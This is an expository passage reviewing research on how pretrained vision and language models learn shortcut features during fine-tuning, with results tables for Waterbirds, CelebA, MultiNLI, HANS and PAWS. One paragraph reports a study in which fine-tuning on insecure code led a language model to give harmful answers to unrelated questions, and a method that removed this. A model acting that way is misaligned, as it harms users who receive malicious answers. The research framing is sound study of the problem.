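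Changing the features can also damage what pretraining provided. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Unlike the probes used to measure decodability, these train on the task's ordinary, unbalanced data. They showed that in a two-layer linear network, gradient descent changes the features only in directions that occur in the training inputs. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. They call this feature distortion.

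Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the pretrained network computes one feature, ½x₁ + ½x₂, and all training inputs have x₂ = 0. Linear probing gives the feature a weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning starts with a last-layer weight of zero and raises both that weight and the coefficient of x₁ until their product is 1, at about 0.94 and 1.06. The coefficient of x₂ stays at ½, so the network computes x₁ + 0.47x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, but the network's response to x₂ is less than half of what it should be.

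Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, fine-tuning from a random or zero last layer has this problem throughout training, even if the pretrained features are perfect. They tested the prediction on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differed from the training images. Linear probing averaged 66.2% accuracy on the shifted images and fine-tuning 59.3%, although fine-tuning did better on images like those in training. Using the shifted images to choose the best stopping point narrowed the gap only slightly, to 67.1% against 61.3%.

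These experiments concern changes in the data generally, and the theorem applies directly to shortcuts only in the extreme case where bird and background agree in every training image. The direction in which they differ is then missing from the training data, as x₂ was. With 5% minority images, that direction is present but rare, and the proof no longer applies.

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) paired photographs of ten kinds of object with handwritten digits. Each kind usually came with the same digit, such as a 2 for birds. The object defined the label and the digit was the shortcut. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and tested the trained model on photographs from a different collection paired with random digits.

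| Training method | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The comparison with training from scratch probably exaggerates how much pretraining affects shortcut reliance, because a network trained from scratch may also be worse at recognising photographs from a new collection.

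The column for λ = 1 is the most informative. The digit there predicts the training labels perfectly, so the linear probe could have relied on it entirely. The probe still scored 77% on random digits, which suggests that the pretrained representation carries the object more strongly than the digit, the first outcome in the earlier table. Fine-tuning began with the same representation but ended at 27%. The simple model with trainable strengths predicts the opposite, that the object would keep its initial lead.

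A likely reason is that how quickly a feature is learned depends on more than its strength in the last representation. A digit is easy to extract from pixels, so small changes to the earlier layers can strengthen it quickly. The β values of Fazla and Hashemi can in principle account for this, because their kernel includes the effect of every weight in the network. The core feature can therefore be learned before the digit when only the last layer trains, but after it when all the layers train. However, Trivedi and colleagues measured only final accuracy, so their results don't show when during fine-tuning the network came to rely on the digit.

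Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which avoids most of the loss. The last layer already fits the pretrained features when fine-tuning begins, so those features change much less. But this also preserves whatever order the frozen features produce. Trivedi and colleagues warn that if the probe relies on the shortcut, the model may continue to rely on it during fine-tuning, because little of the gradient reaches the core feature.

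Even a good probe may protect the pretrained features only temporarily. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a task that requires all the pretrained features and one new one. Before the new feature forms, the weights on the old features compensate for its absence. Once it forms, those weights must readjust, which distorts the old features. In their simulation with 20 old features, probing first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as under ordinary fine-tuning. Training the last layer much faster than the hidden layer nearly eliminated the distortion and still produced the new feature.

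Their model has no shortcut, but if it had one, the compensation would be harmful. If pretraining had supplied the background feature but not the bird feature, the background's weight would grow to compensate for the missing feature. Their result also indicates that the frozen-feature derivation is a fair approximation to fine-tuning when the earlier layers learn much more slowly than the last.

### When the model can already do the task

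The derivation assumes a new last layer, so every example begins with the same loss. But language models often keep their output layer during fine-tuning and may already perform the task well before it begins. A strong core skill then has the opposite effect on the gradient, contributing little to the updates because the model makes few mistakes that the skill could correct.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea. Their main example is a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples teach the model to write the code, but they also all read like the work of a malicious author. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this shared malice as the shortcut. They assume that it has a much larger gradient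 than the task ("spurious means surprising"), because the model can already write code but would not predict malice in every example.

If the assumption holds, and the task is varied while the shortcut is uniform, they prove that the largest component of the change in the weights points approximately along the shortcut. Their method fine-tunes the model once to find that component, then fine-tunes again from the start, removing the component from every gradient. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the task performance of ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier experiment by other researchers also fits, because fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not produce harmful answers to unrelated questions when the code came with an educational purpose.

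This evidence for the assumption is indirect, since removing the component could work even if the shortcut's gradient were large for some other reason. The setting also differs from Waterbirds, because the shortcut is a property of the text the model learns to produce and every training example has it, so there is no minority group. In the derivation, the feature that the model's outputs reflect first is also most of what fine-tuning adds. Here the two may differ, because the outputs reflect the core skill before fine-tuning starts, but most of what fine-tuning adds may be the shortcut.

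## What do measurements on image classifiers show?

Qiu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from both pretrained and random weights and, during training, tracked the correlations and decoded correlations defined earlier. This comparison is the most direct test of whether pretraining changes the learning order.

### Training curves from pretrained and random weights

Their first task was Dominoes, the stacked-image task described earlier. The core feature was whether a photograph showed a car or a truck. The shortcut was a second image that agreed with the label in 95% of the training examples. They tried three shortcuts of increasing difficulty: handwritten 0s and 1s, handwritten 7s and 9s, and pictures of dresses and coats.

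With ImageNet weights, the core feature was highly decodable from the start, and the predictions' correlation with the shortcut stayed low throughout training. An easier shortcut or a higher correlation strength had little effect on this network but a larger effect on the one that started from random weights. ImageNet has several categories of car and truck but none of handwritten digits, so pretraining probably strengthened mainly the core feature.

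This result is hard to reconcile with Trivedi and colleagues' finding that their fine-tuned network relied heavily on digits paired with photographs. Their task had ten classes and their test photographs came from a different collection, which makes the object harder to recognise. The two studies also used different pretraining. A fine-tuned network may therefore have a low reliance on digits only when the pretrained object feature is very strong for the task.

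On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues report that the network with random weights failed to learn the bird at all. Kirichenko and colleagues give numbers for the same comparison on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task in CelebA is to tell whether a person is blond, and gender is the shortcut because nearly all the blond people are women. The table gives worst-group accuracy with the network's own last layer and with one refitted on group-balanced images.

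| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, own last layer | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, own last layer | CelebA, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Random weights, trained on the task | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, not fine-tuned | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

A refitted accuracy of 53.9% is barely above chance, so the features of the Waterbirds network trained from scratch contained little usable information about the bird. This limits what the comparison can show about the order in which features are learned, because that network hardly learned the core feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failure to the small training set. On CelebA, which has more than thirty times as many images, the network trained from scratch came within about seven points of the pretrained one before refitting and within about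 three points after.

The failure on Waterbirds also depends on how the network is trained. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained a smaller ResNet-18 from scratch on their own version of the dataset, with backgrounds chosen at random. It misclassified only 7.1% of the test images. Always answering "landbird" would give an error of about 22%, so this network had learned to recognise birds.

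They then replaced most of the training images with ones in which the shortcut matched the label, which made the shortcut informative. The next table gives the error on test images where the shortcut carries no information about the label. In the CIFAR-10 task, the model has to recognise ten kinds of object, and the shortcut is a handwritten digit blended into a corner of the image.

| Dataset | Share of images replaced | Fine-tuned: error without → with shortcut | From scratch: error without → with shortcut |
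|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 15/16 | 2.1% → 8.5% | 7.1% → 26.9% |
| Waterbirds | 127/128 | 2.1% → 18.2% | 7.1% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15/16 | 4.3% → 11.5% | 7.0% → 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 127/128 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 7.0% → 48.4% |
| CelebA | 15/16 | 5.9% → 11.3% | 6.3% → 11.3% |
| CelebA | 127/128 | 5.9% → 19.4% | 6.3% → 21.4% |

With 15/16 of the images replaced, the shortcut lowered the fine-tuned network's score on Waterbirds by 6.4 points and that of the network trained from scratch by 19.8. The CIFAR-10 results are similar. On CelebA, pretraining made almost no difference, with a drop of 5.4 points with it and 5.0 without. In both studies, pretraining helped a lot on Waterbirds and only a little on CelebA. This is roughly what one would expect if pretraining helps by supplying the core feature, since ImageNet's categories include birds but not hair colours.

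### Decodability before and after fine-tuning

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked how much of a network's representation of the core feature comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. They refitted the last layer of each pretrained network on group-balanced images before and after fine-tuning.

An ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% in this way, and 92.9% after fine-tuning. In the same paper's main experiments, fine-tuning got the same kind of network to only 91.1%, so the gain is about three to five points. For a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the Waterbirds species, the gain was 0.3 points. Fine-tuning therefore added little to what these networks already encoded about the bird.

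On CelebA, fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50 in the first table from 73.1% to 88.3%, a gain of 15 points. The best network without fine-tuning reached 88.3% and the best with it reached 92.2%, but these are different networks, so the smaller gap understates the effect of fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues also tested satellite images and chest X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuning improved the decodability of the core feature in every network they tried. The a description that both features are there from the start is therefore fair for Waterbirds but poor for these other tasks.

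They also measured how decodable the shortcut was. On CelebA, gender became less decodable during fine-tuning in many of the networks. On Waterbirds, the decodability of the background showed no consistent trend. After fine-tuning, a refitted last layer identified the background with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%, the same as for the bird. Qiu and colleagues also found the two features about equally decodable on Waterbirds, with decoded correlations of 0.83 for both, which corresponds to accuracies of about 92% and 91%.

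High decodability after training is weak evidence that a network learned the feature from the task. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch only to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then refitted its last layer to classify the non-digit half of a stacked image. The refitted network told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Features learned for one task can be good enough for another if the second task is easy. Measurements before fine-tuning give a baseline for judging any later gain.

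### What the predictions depend on after fine-tuning

A classifier can rely on the background even when its pretrained features are not fine-tuned. Kirichenko and colleagues froze an ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained a new last layer on ordinary photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. The resulting classifier was 92% accurate on objects against a black background but only 86% accurate on objects against randomly chosen backgrounds.

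Their Waterbirds experiment with grey backgrounds, mentioned at the start, shows a larger effect. They also ran the task in reverse, with the background as the label and the bird as the shortcut. In the table, "shortcut removed" means a bird on plain grey in the original task and a background without a bird in the reversed one. All figures are worst-group accuracies for fine-tuned ResNet-50s.

| Training images | Classify the bird: ordinary images | Classify the bird: shortcut removed | Classify the background: ordinary images | Classify the background: shortcut removed |
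|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, λ = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| λ = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| λ = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Shortcut removed | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

At λ = 0.95, removing the background raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points, but this gap alone doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. The network in the last row was trained without real backgrounds, so it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, yet its accuracy also drops by 20 points on ordinary images. Unfamiliar scenery apparently lowers accuracy by itself. It is better to compare two networks that were both trained with backgrounds. On ordinary images, the one trained on balanced groups scored 91.9% and the one trained at λ = 0.95 scored 73.8%, so the correlation in the training data lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

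When the task was reversed so that the background was the label, the bird interfered with the network's predictions about as much as the background had in the original task. If the background were a much stronger feature in this pretrained network, the bird should have had far less effect. The two features seem to have similar strengths, as in the earlier case where pretraining leaves neither clearly stronger and the network relies on both.

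They also compared the network's output for a complete image with its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the complete image was close to the sum of the other two, which supports the simple additive model used in the previous section. It correlated more closely with the output for the bird than with the output for the background. A fine-tuned network of this kind relies mostly on the bird, and misclassifies an image when a misleading background contributes more to the output than an indistinct bird does.

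This helps to explain how Qiu and colleagues could find that pretrained networks have a low correlation with the shortcut while Kirichenko and colleagues claim that the networks rely heavily on it. If no group scores below 73.8%, accuracy on images where bird and background disagree is at least 73.8%, so the spurious correlation (A − D in the earlier notation) can't exceed 1 − 0.738, or about 0.26. The same network can still misclassify about a quarter of the images in its worst group.

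Pretraining doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues found many pretrained networks with a worst-group accuracy of around 20% on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with several settings for the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the random cropping and flipping of training images. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but only from 88.0% to 92.9% after they refitted the last layer. Fine-tuning settings thus affect which features a network uses to make predictions far more than which features it encodes.

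### Where the damage arises in the network

Refitting the last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that most of the problem lies in that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by controlling which parts of a network the shortcut could affect. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, and trained two copies side by side. One copy was trained only on clean images, in which the shortcut was uninformative. The other shared some blocks with the first, and its remaining blocks were trained on skewed images, in which the shortcut nearly always matched the label. They also did the reverse, sharing blocks trained on skewed images and training the rest on clean ones.

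These mixed networks were used to measure two quantities, encoding and forgetting. Encoding is the part of the damage that disappears when a network's early blocks learn from clean images and its later blocks from skewed ones. Forgetting is the part that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed images and the later blocks from clean ones. Increasing the number of shared blocks one at a time made it possible to calculate how much each block adds to these quantities.

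For a fine-tuned ResNet-18 on Waterbirds with 127/128 of the images replaced, the contributions were as follows.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |

The last layer accounts for 67% of the forgetting, meaning that training it on clean images removes that share of the damage even when the features beneath it come from skewed images. The shortcut raised this network's error from 2.1% to 18.2%, so a clean last layer would bring it down to about 7.5%. The remaining five points or so come from the features themselves, and refitting the last layer can't repair this part of the harm done by fine-tuning on strongly skewed data.

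The encoding figure for the last layer is more surprising. When the features come from clean images and only the last layer is trained on skewed ones, almost none of the damage occurs, even though the background matches the bird in about 99.6% of the skewed images. The condition derived in the previous section offers an explanation, since even at this correlation strength the core feature leads if it is as strong as the shortcut. Fine-tuning on clean images rewards strengthening the bird feature but not the background feature. The result may somewhat overstate the quality of the features, because the last layer was trained on the same birds that the features had already been trained to separate.

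Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. The forgetting happened mostly in deep layers in every dataset they tried, but where the encoding happened depended on the shortcut. For the digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, a small vision transformer did 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block did about 60% in all four architectures, and in the Waterbirds table above, the fourth and fifth blocks together did 63%. A shortcut that takes more computation to recognise presumably has to be encoded later.

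Here, "first" and "forget" refer to the order from the network's input to its output, not the order of events in training. Forgetting is measured against a network trained on clean images, so a core feature counts as forgotten whether the skewed network learned it and then lost it or never learned it.

### From final scores to learning order

Most of the results so far describe networks at the end of training, so they don't show whether a network learned the shortcut first. In the invented example from the first section, the network reached perfect accuracy on every group whether it had first relied on the background or the bird. A poor final score doesn't show the order either, because the network may have relied on the shortcut throughout training or come to rely on it late.

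Izmailov and colleagues measured decodability over time by refitting the last layer at successive points during fine-tuning. On every dataset, five epochs or fewer were enough for nearly the best worst-group accuracy. After that, the accuracy with a refitted last layer stayed about the same, even when the network's own accuracy got worse. On Waterbirds, both features are highly decodable before fine-tuning, so it makes little sense to ask which becomes decodable first. On CelebA, the decodability of hair colour could still improve a lot when fine-tuning began, while that of gender tended to decline, so gender, the shortcut, may well have had a head start.

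The curves of Qiu and colleagues are the best evidence from predictions that a network pretrained on ImageNet can skip the period in which it mainly follows the shortcut, but they could have missed a brief one. An epoch was about 16 weight updates on Waterbirds (500 images in batches of 32) and nearly 80 on Dominoes. In the linear model of the previous section, strong pretrained features can produce an early preference after a single update. The curves also come from one architecture with one kind of pretraining, and models such as CLIP, which learns from captioned images, might behave differently.

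Some evidence suggests that worst-group accuracy can fall as fine-tuning continues, the opposite of what the usual account predicts. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned networks on CelebA while sampling blond and non-blond people equally often. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 76.8% during training but ended at 46.1%. On Waterbirds it fell from 74.5% to 65.4%. In both cases, the core feature remained about as decodable as before.

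These networks may have used the core feature first and the shortcut later, but balanced sampling could also explain the result. Sampling the classes equally makes a network more likely to predict "blond", which helps with the rare blond men. Once the network fits nearly all its training images, they produce little loss however often it sees them, so the benefit may fade. The final 46.1% is close to the 44.0% that the same kind of network reached without balanced sampling, which is consistent with this explanation. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the correlation with gender at both points.

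The evidence on training errors is the least settled. Sagawa and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights, and after one epoch their network classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images correctly. That looks like the classic shortcut phase, which Qiu and colleagues did not see in their pretrained network's predictions. The class imbalance discussed earlier may explain part of the difference, because it can lower worst-group accuracy without raising the correlation with the background. Qiu and colleagues gave waterbirds extra weight in training to correct for their rarity, which would remove most of this effect.

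The same paper nevertheless lists Waterbirds among the datasets in which the shortcut phase is distinct enough for a network's early mistakes to identify minority examples. Such mistakes can be informative even when the spurious correlation is low. Suppose that early in fine-tuning a network correctly classifies 98% of majority images and 78% of minority images, a spurious correlation of only 0.20. On the Waterbirds training set, it would misclassify about 91 majority images and 53 minority images. Minority images would make up 37% of the errors, compared with 5% of the training set, but the errors would include less than a quarter of all minority images.

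## What do measurements on language models show?

Pretraining on text gives a language model detailed knowledge of words, and the best-known shortcuts in text classification are words. Meaning, however, depends on how words combine. If a pretrained model encodes single words more strongly than their combinations, it should learn the shortcut first during fine-tuning, unlike on Waterbirds, where pretraining supplies a strong bird feature.

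### Words that act as shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The standard dataset is MultiNLI (MNLI), with about 393,000 training pairs. A negation word such as "never" in the second sentence predicts contradiction, and high word overlap between the sentences predicts entailment.

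McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test set in 2019 to expose reliance on word overlap. In every HANS pair, the first sentence contains all the words of the second, but in half the pairs it does not entail the second. For instance, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". The PAWS test set does the same for paraphrase detection, with pairs of sentences that share the same words but differ in meaning. In toxicity detection, the usual shortcut is a mention of a group, such as women or Muslims.

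Some of these cues are much weaker than the background in Waterbirds. In the 206,175 MultiNLI training pairs that Izmailov and colleagues used, only 7% have a negation word in the second sentence, and 76% of those are contradictions. A classifier using only negation would be about 38% accurate, compared with 33% for always answering "entailment". In their toxicity dataset, CivilComments, 16% of comments that mention a listed group are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. A classifier using only the mention would be most accurate if it labeled every comment non-toxic. Because a model can gain little accuracy on either dataset from the shortcut alone, a distinct early phase like the one in the invented bird example is unlikely. The shortcut more likely biases the model while it learns other things.

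### Negation is easier to decode than inference

Izmailov and colleagues measured decodability in BERT and its successor DeBERTa on MultiNLI, before and after fine-tuning. They fitted one classifier to predict the relation between the two sentences, which is the core feature, and another to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Guessing would give about 33% for the relation and 50% for negation.

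| Model | Relation, before | Negation, before | Relation, after | Negation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 69.9% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 57.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 66.4% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

On Waterbirds, both features were highly decodable before fine-tuning. In BERT, the relation was barely decodable, while negation, the shortcut, was at least partly decodable and so had an advantage by this measure. The two features were much closer in decodability in DeBERTa-Large.

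Pretraining still reduces the imbalance. A BERT-Base network trained on MultiNLI from random weights ended with 94.9% for negation but 45.4% for the relation.

The low starting figures probably understate how much information BERT's representations contain. BERT's classification layer reads a single vector for the whole input, and the vectors for individual words may contain information that fine-tuning can quickly combine. But single-word features seem to form more easily. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports results from probing a language model at intervals during pretraining. Probe accuracy rose from chance to about 97% within 1,000 training steps for features that depended on one word, but improved gradually and levelled off near 77% for features that depended on several.

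### Counterexamples take longer to fit

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence on timing in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for up to 20 epochs on either MNLI or QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

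| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, random weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues attribute both results to the counterexamples in the training data. MNLI has 727 pairs like the difficult half of HANS, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first does not imply the second. QQP has 247 pairs like those in PAWS.

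Removing the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap from MNLI, 6.4% of the data, left most of the pretrained models close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause this drop. So pretraining seems to help a model generalise from a few counterexamples, but the model still needs them.

The number of examples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and have more complicated grammar.

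They also tracked BERT-Base on minority examples, defined as non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out minority pairs improved until around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all pairs. This improvement on held-out pairs shows that the model was not just memorising exceptions, which the fully trained Waterbirds network seems to have done. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than 10 epochs substantially improves its HANS score.

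The loss curves are consistent with BERT learning the overlap rule first and correcting it later, but they can't distinguish this from the effects of rarity or difficulty. Rare or difficult examples take longer to fit even when no shortcut is involved, and these pairs are rare and possibly harder.

Larger models have not eliminated shortcut learning. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) fine-tuned eight models in the ordinary way. The best, T5 with three billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS.

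### When the cue is part of the meaning

Replacing the water behind a gull with a car park doesn't change what the bird is, but deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes what the sentence means. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency for a given label is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change its label to the given one.

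They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. A film director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive review. Negation is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential compounds to a hefty sum, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. Word overlap is similarly often necessary for an entailment, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually destroys the entailment.

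This makes learning order hard to interpret. If "not" affects a model's predictions early in fine-tuning, the model may be learning either the shortcut or the first part of the correct rule. The improved decodability of negation in the MultiNLI table is also ambiguous, because a model that performed inference correctly would need to represent negation too.

Low scores on HANS are ambiguous too. Joshi, Pan and He tested the same fine-tuned models on HANS and on high-overlap pairs from MNLI's validation set. On non-entailed pairs, BERT-Base scored 12.9% on HANS but 82.5% on MNLI, and RoBERTa-Large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. A model that equated overlap with entailment would fail on both. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences beginning with "probably", so some of its difficulty comes from unfamiliar grammar. The removal experiment shows that high-overlap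 counterexamples matter for HANS, but a HANS score alone exaggerates how much a model relies on overlap.

The labels add more noise. One MultiNLI premise says that emergency physicians "may not have the time or interest" but that patients do. The dataset labels this as entailing that patients have time and interest, unlike emergency physicians. A careful reader could object that "may not have" leaves open whether the physicians have them. Whether a rude comment counts as toxic is even more open to dispute. A model may therefore misclassify a training example because its label is doubtful, which matters for any method that treats early mistakes as a sign that an example belongs to a minority group.

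### Encoding grammar and preferring it

Artificial sentences avoid much of this ambiguity because researchers can choose two unrelated features. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. In one task, the linguistic feature was whether the main verb ended in "-ing" and the surface feature was whether the sentence contained "the". The two features agreed in every training sentence, so λ was 1, but disagreed in the test sentences.

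Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between one million and one billion words, and also tested the public RoBERTa-Base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature in isolation. Nearly all could, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the linguistic features.

The models still preferred the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-Base showed any consistent preference for the linguistic one, and even it chose the surface feature much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with counterexamples:

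| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% (the shift was never complete) |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | none on some tasks, about 0.1% on others |

Models encoded the linguistic features long before they relied on them over surface features. The amount of text may not fully explain the results, because RoBERTa-Base was also trained on more varied text and was larger than some of the other models. The choice of surface feature also mattered, since most models did not rely on sentence length even without counterexamples, but many relied on whether the sentence was in title case.

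### Extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that when two features are both decodable, which one a model uses depends on how easily the model can extract each. They measured this ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL).

Imagine sending someone the yes-or-no labels for 1,000 sentences that they already have. One bit per label makes 1,000 bits. You can save some by working in batches. After each batch, you and the recipient train identical classifiers on all the labels sent so far, and use their predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the classifier gives probability p then costs

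−log₂ p bits

so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. The MDL is the total cost.

Suppose we encode 1,000 labels, and the first 10 take one bit each. For an easy feature, the classifier then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, so the other 990 labels take about 14 bits and the total is about 24. For a harder feature, the classifier gives the next 490 correct labels a probability of only 0.6 and reaches 0.99 for the last 500, so the total is about 378 bits. Both classifiers end up equally accurate, but the harder feature's labels take about 16 times as many bits. MDL reflects how much data a classifier needs to learn a feature, which final accuracy does not show.

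Lovering and colleagues divided the shortcut's MDL by the core feature's, so a ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. They generated sentences for 20 pairs of features and fine-tuned models to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. They started with 2,000 sentences in which both features were present or both were absent, then added counterexamples until the model classified almost perfectly.

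The higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was the easier one, models used it even without counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Showing this would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and checking whether the model's choice changes.

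These experiments measure what a model prefers after training. In the frozen-feature derivation, adding 1% of counterexamples reduces the shortcut's early contribution by 2%. If so few counterexamples reverse a model's final preference, they probably do so later in training, after the model has fitted the majority examples. Runs without counterexamples are better evidence of which feature a model learns first, because nothing in the training data corrects an early reliance on the shortcut.

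Extractability also seems to matter in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained on rewards for its own outputs instead of on correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive continuations of film reviews if the prompt had the core feature and negative ones if it didn't. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. Without counterexamples in training, the model received higher rewards on test prompts that separated the two features when the core feature was easier to extract.

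Harder core features again needed more counterexamples. The model started doing well on prompts with only the shortcut when counterexamples made up 1% of training prompts in one task, 5% in the rating task and 50% in a task that depended on counting spaces. The last figure is misleading because that model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which is correct for every counterexample. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model did badly on prompts with neither feature, so their correlations describe only runs that went reasonably well.

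### Why a probe can mispredict fine-tuning

A large comparison of text features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, suggests that a linear probe on the frozen representation only partly predicts which of two features the model will rely on after fine-tuning. Such predictions would be convenient because probes take little compute. The experiment covered 37 features, from the language of a passage to whether it contained a planted word, in 663 pairs. In each pair, the two features agreed in every training passage. For example, all the code had Spanish text and all the prose was English in training, and the test used English code and Spanish prose.

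The experimenter gave each feature a single strength rating, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two ratings predicted which feature the classifier would follow. For pairs of features not used to calculate the ratings, the predictions were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% of the time for probes. The two methods needed separate ratings, because the rank correlation between a feature's rating for fine-tuning and its rating for probes was only 0.63.

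Much as the frozen-feature derivation predicts, the probe's strengths depended mainly on how far a feature shifted the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage. Fine-tuned models picked up some features, such as a single planted string, much more readily than this average would suggest. This is probably because averaging over a whole passage dilutes a cue that occurs in one place, whereas fine-tuning can teach the model to attend to it. Measuring the shift at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, instead of averaging it over the passage raised its rank correlation with fine-tuning strength from 0.63 to 0.85.

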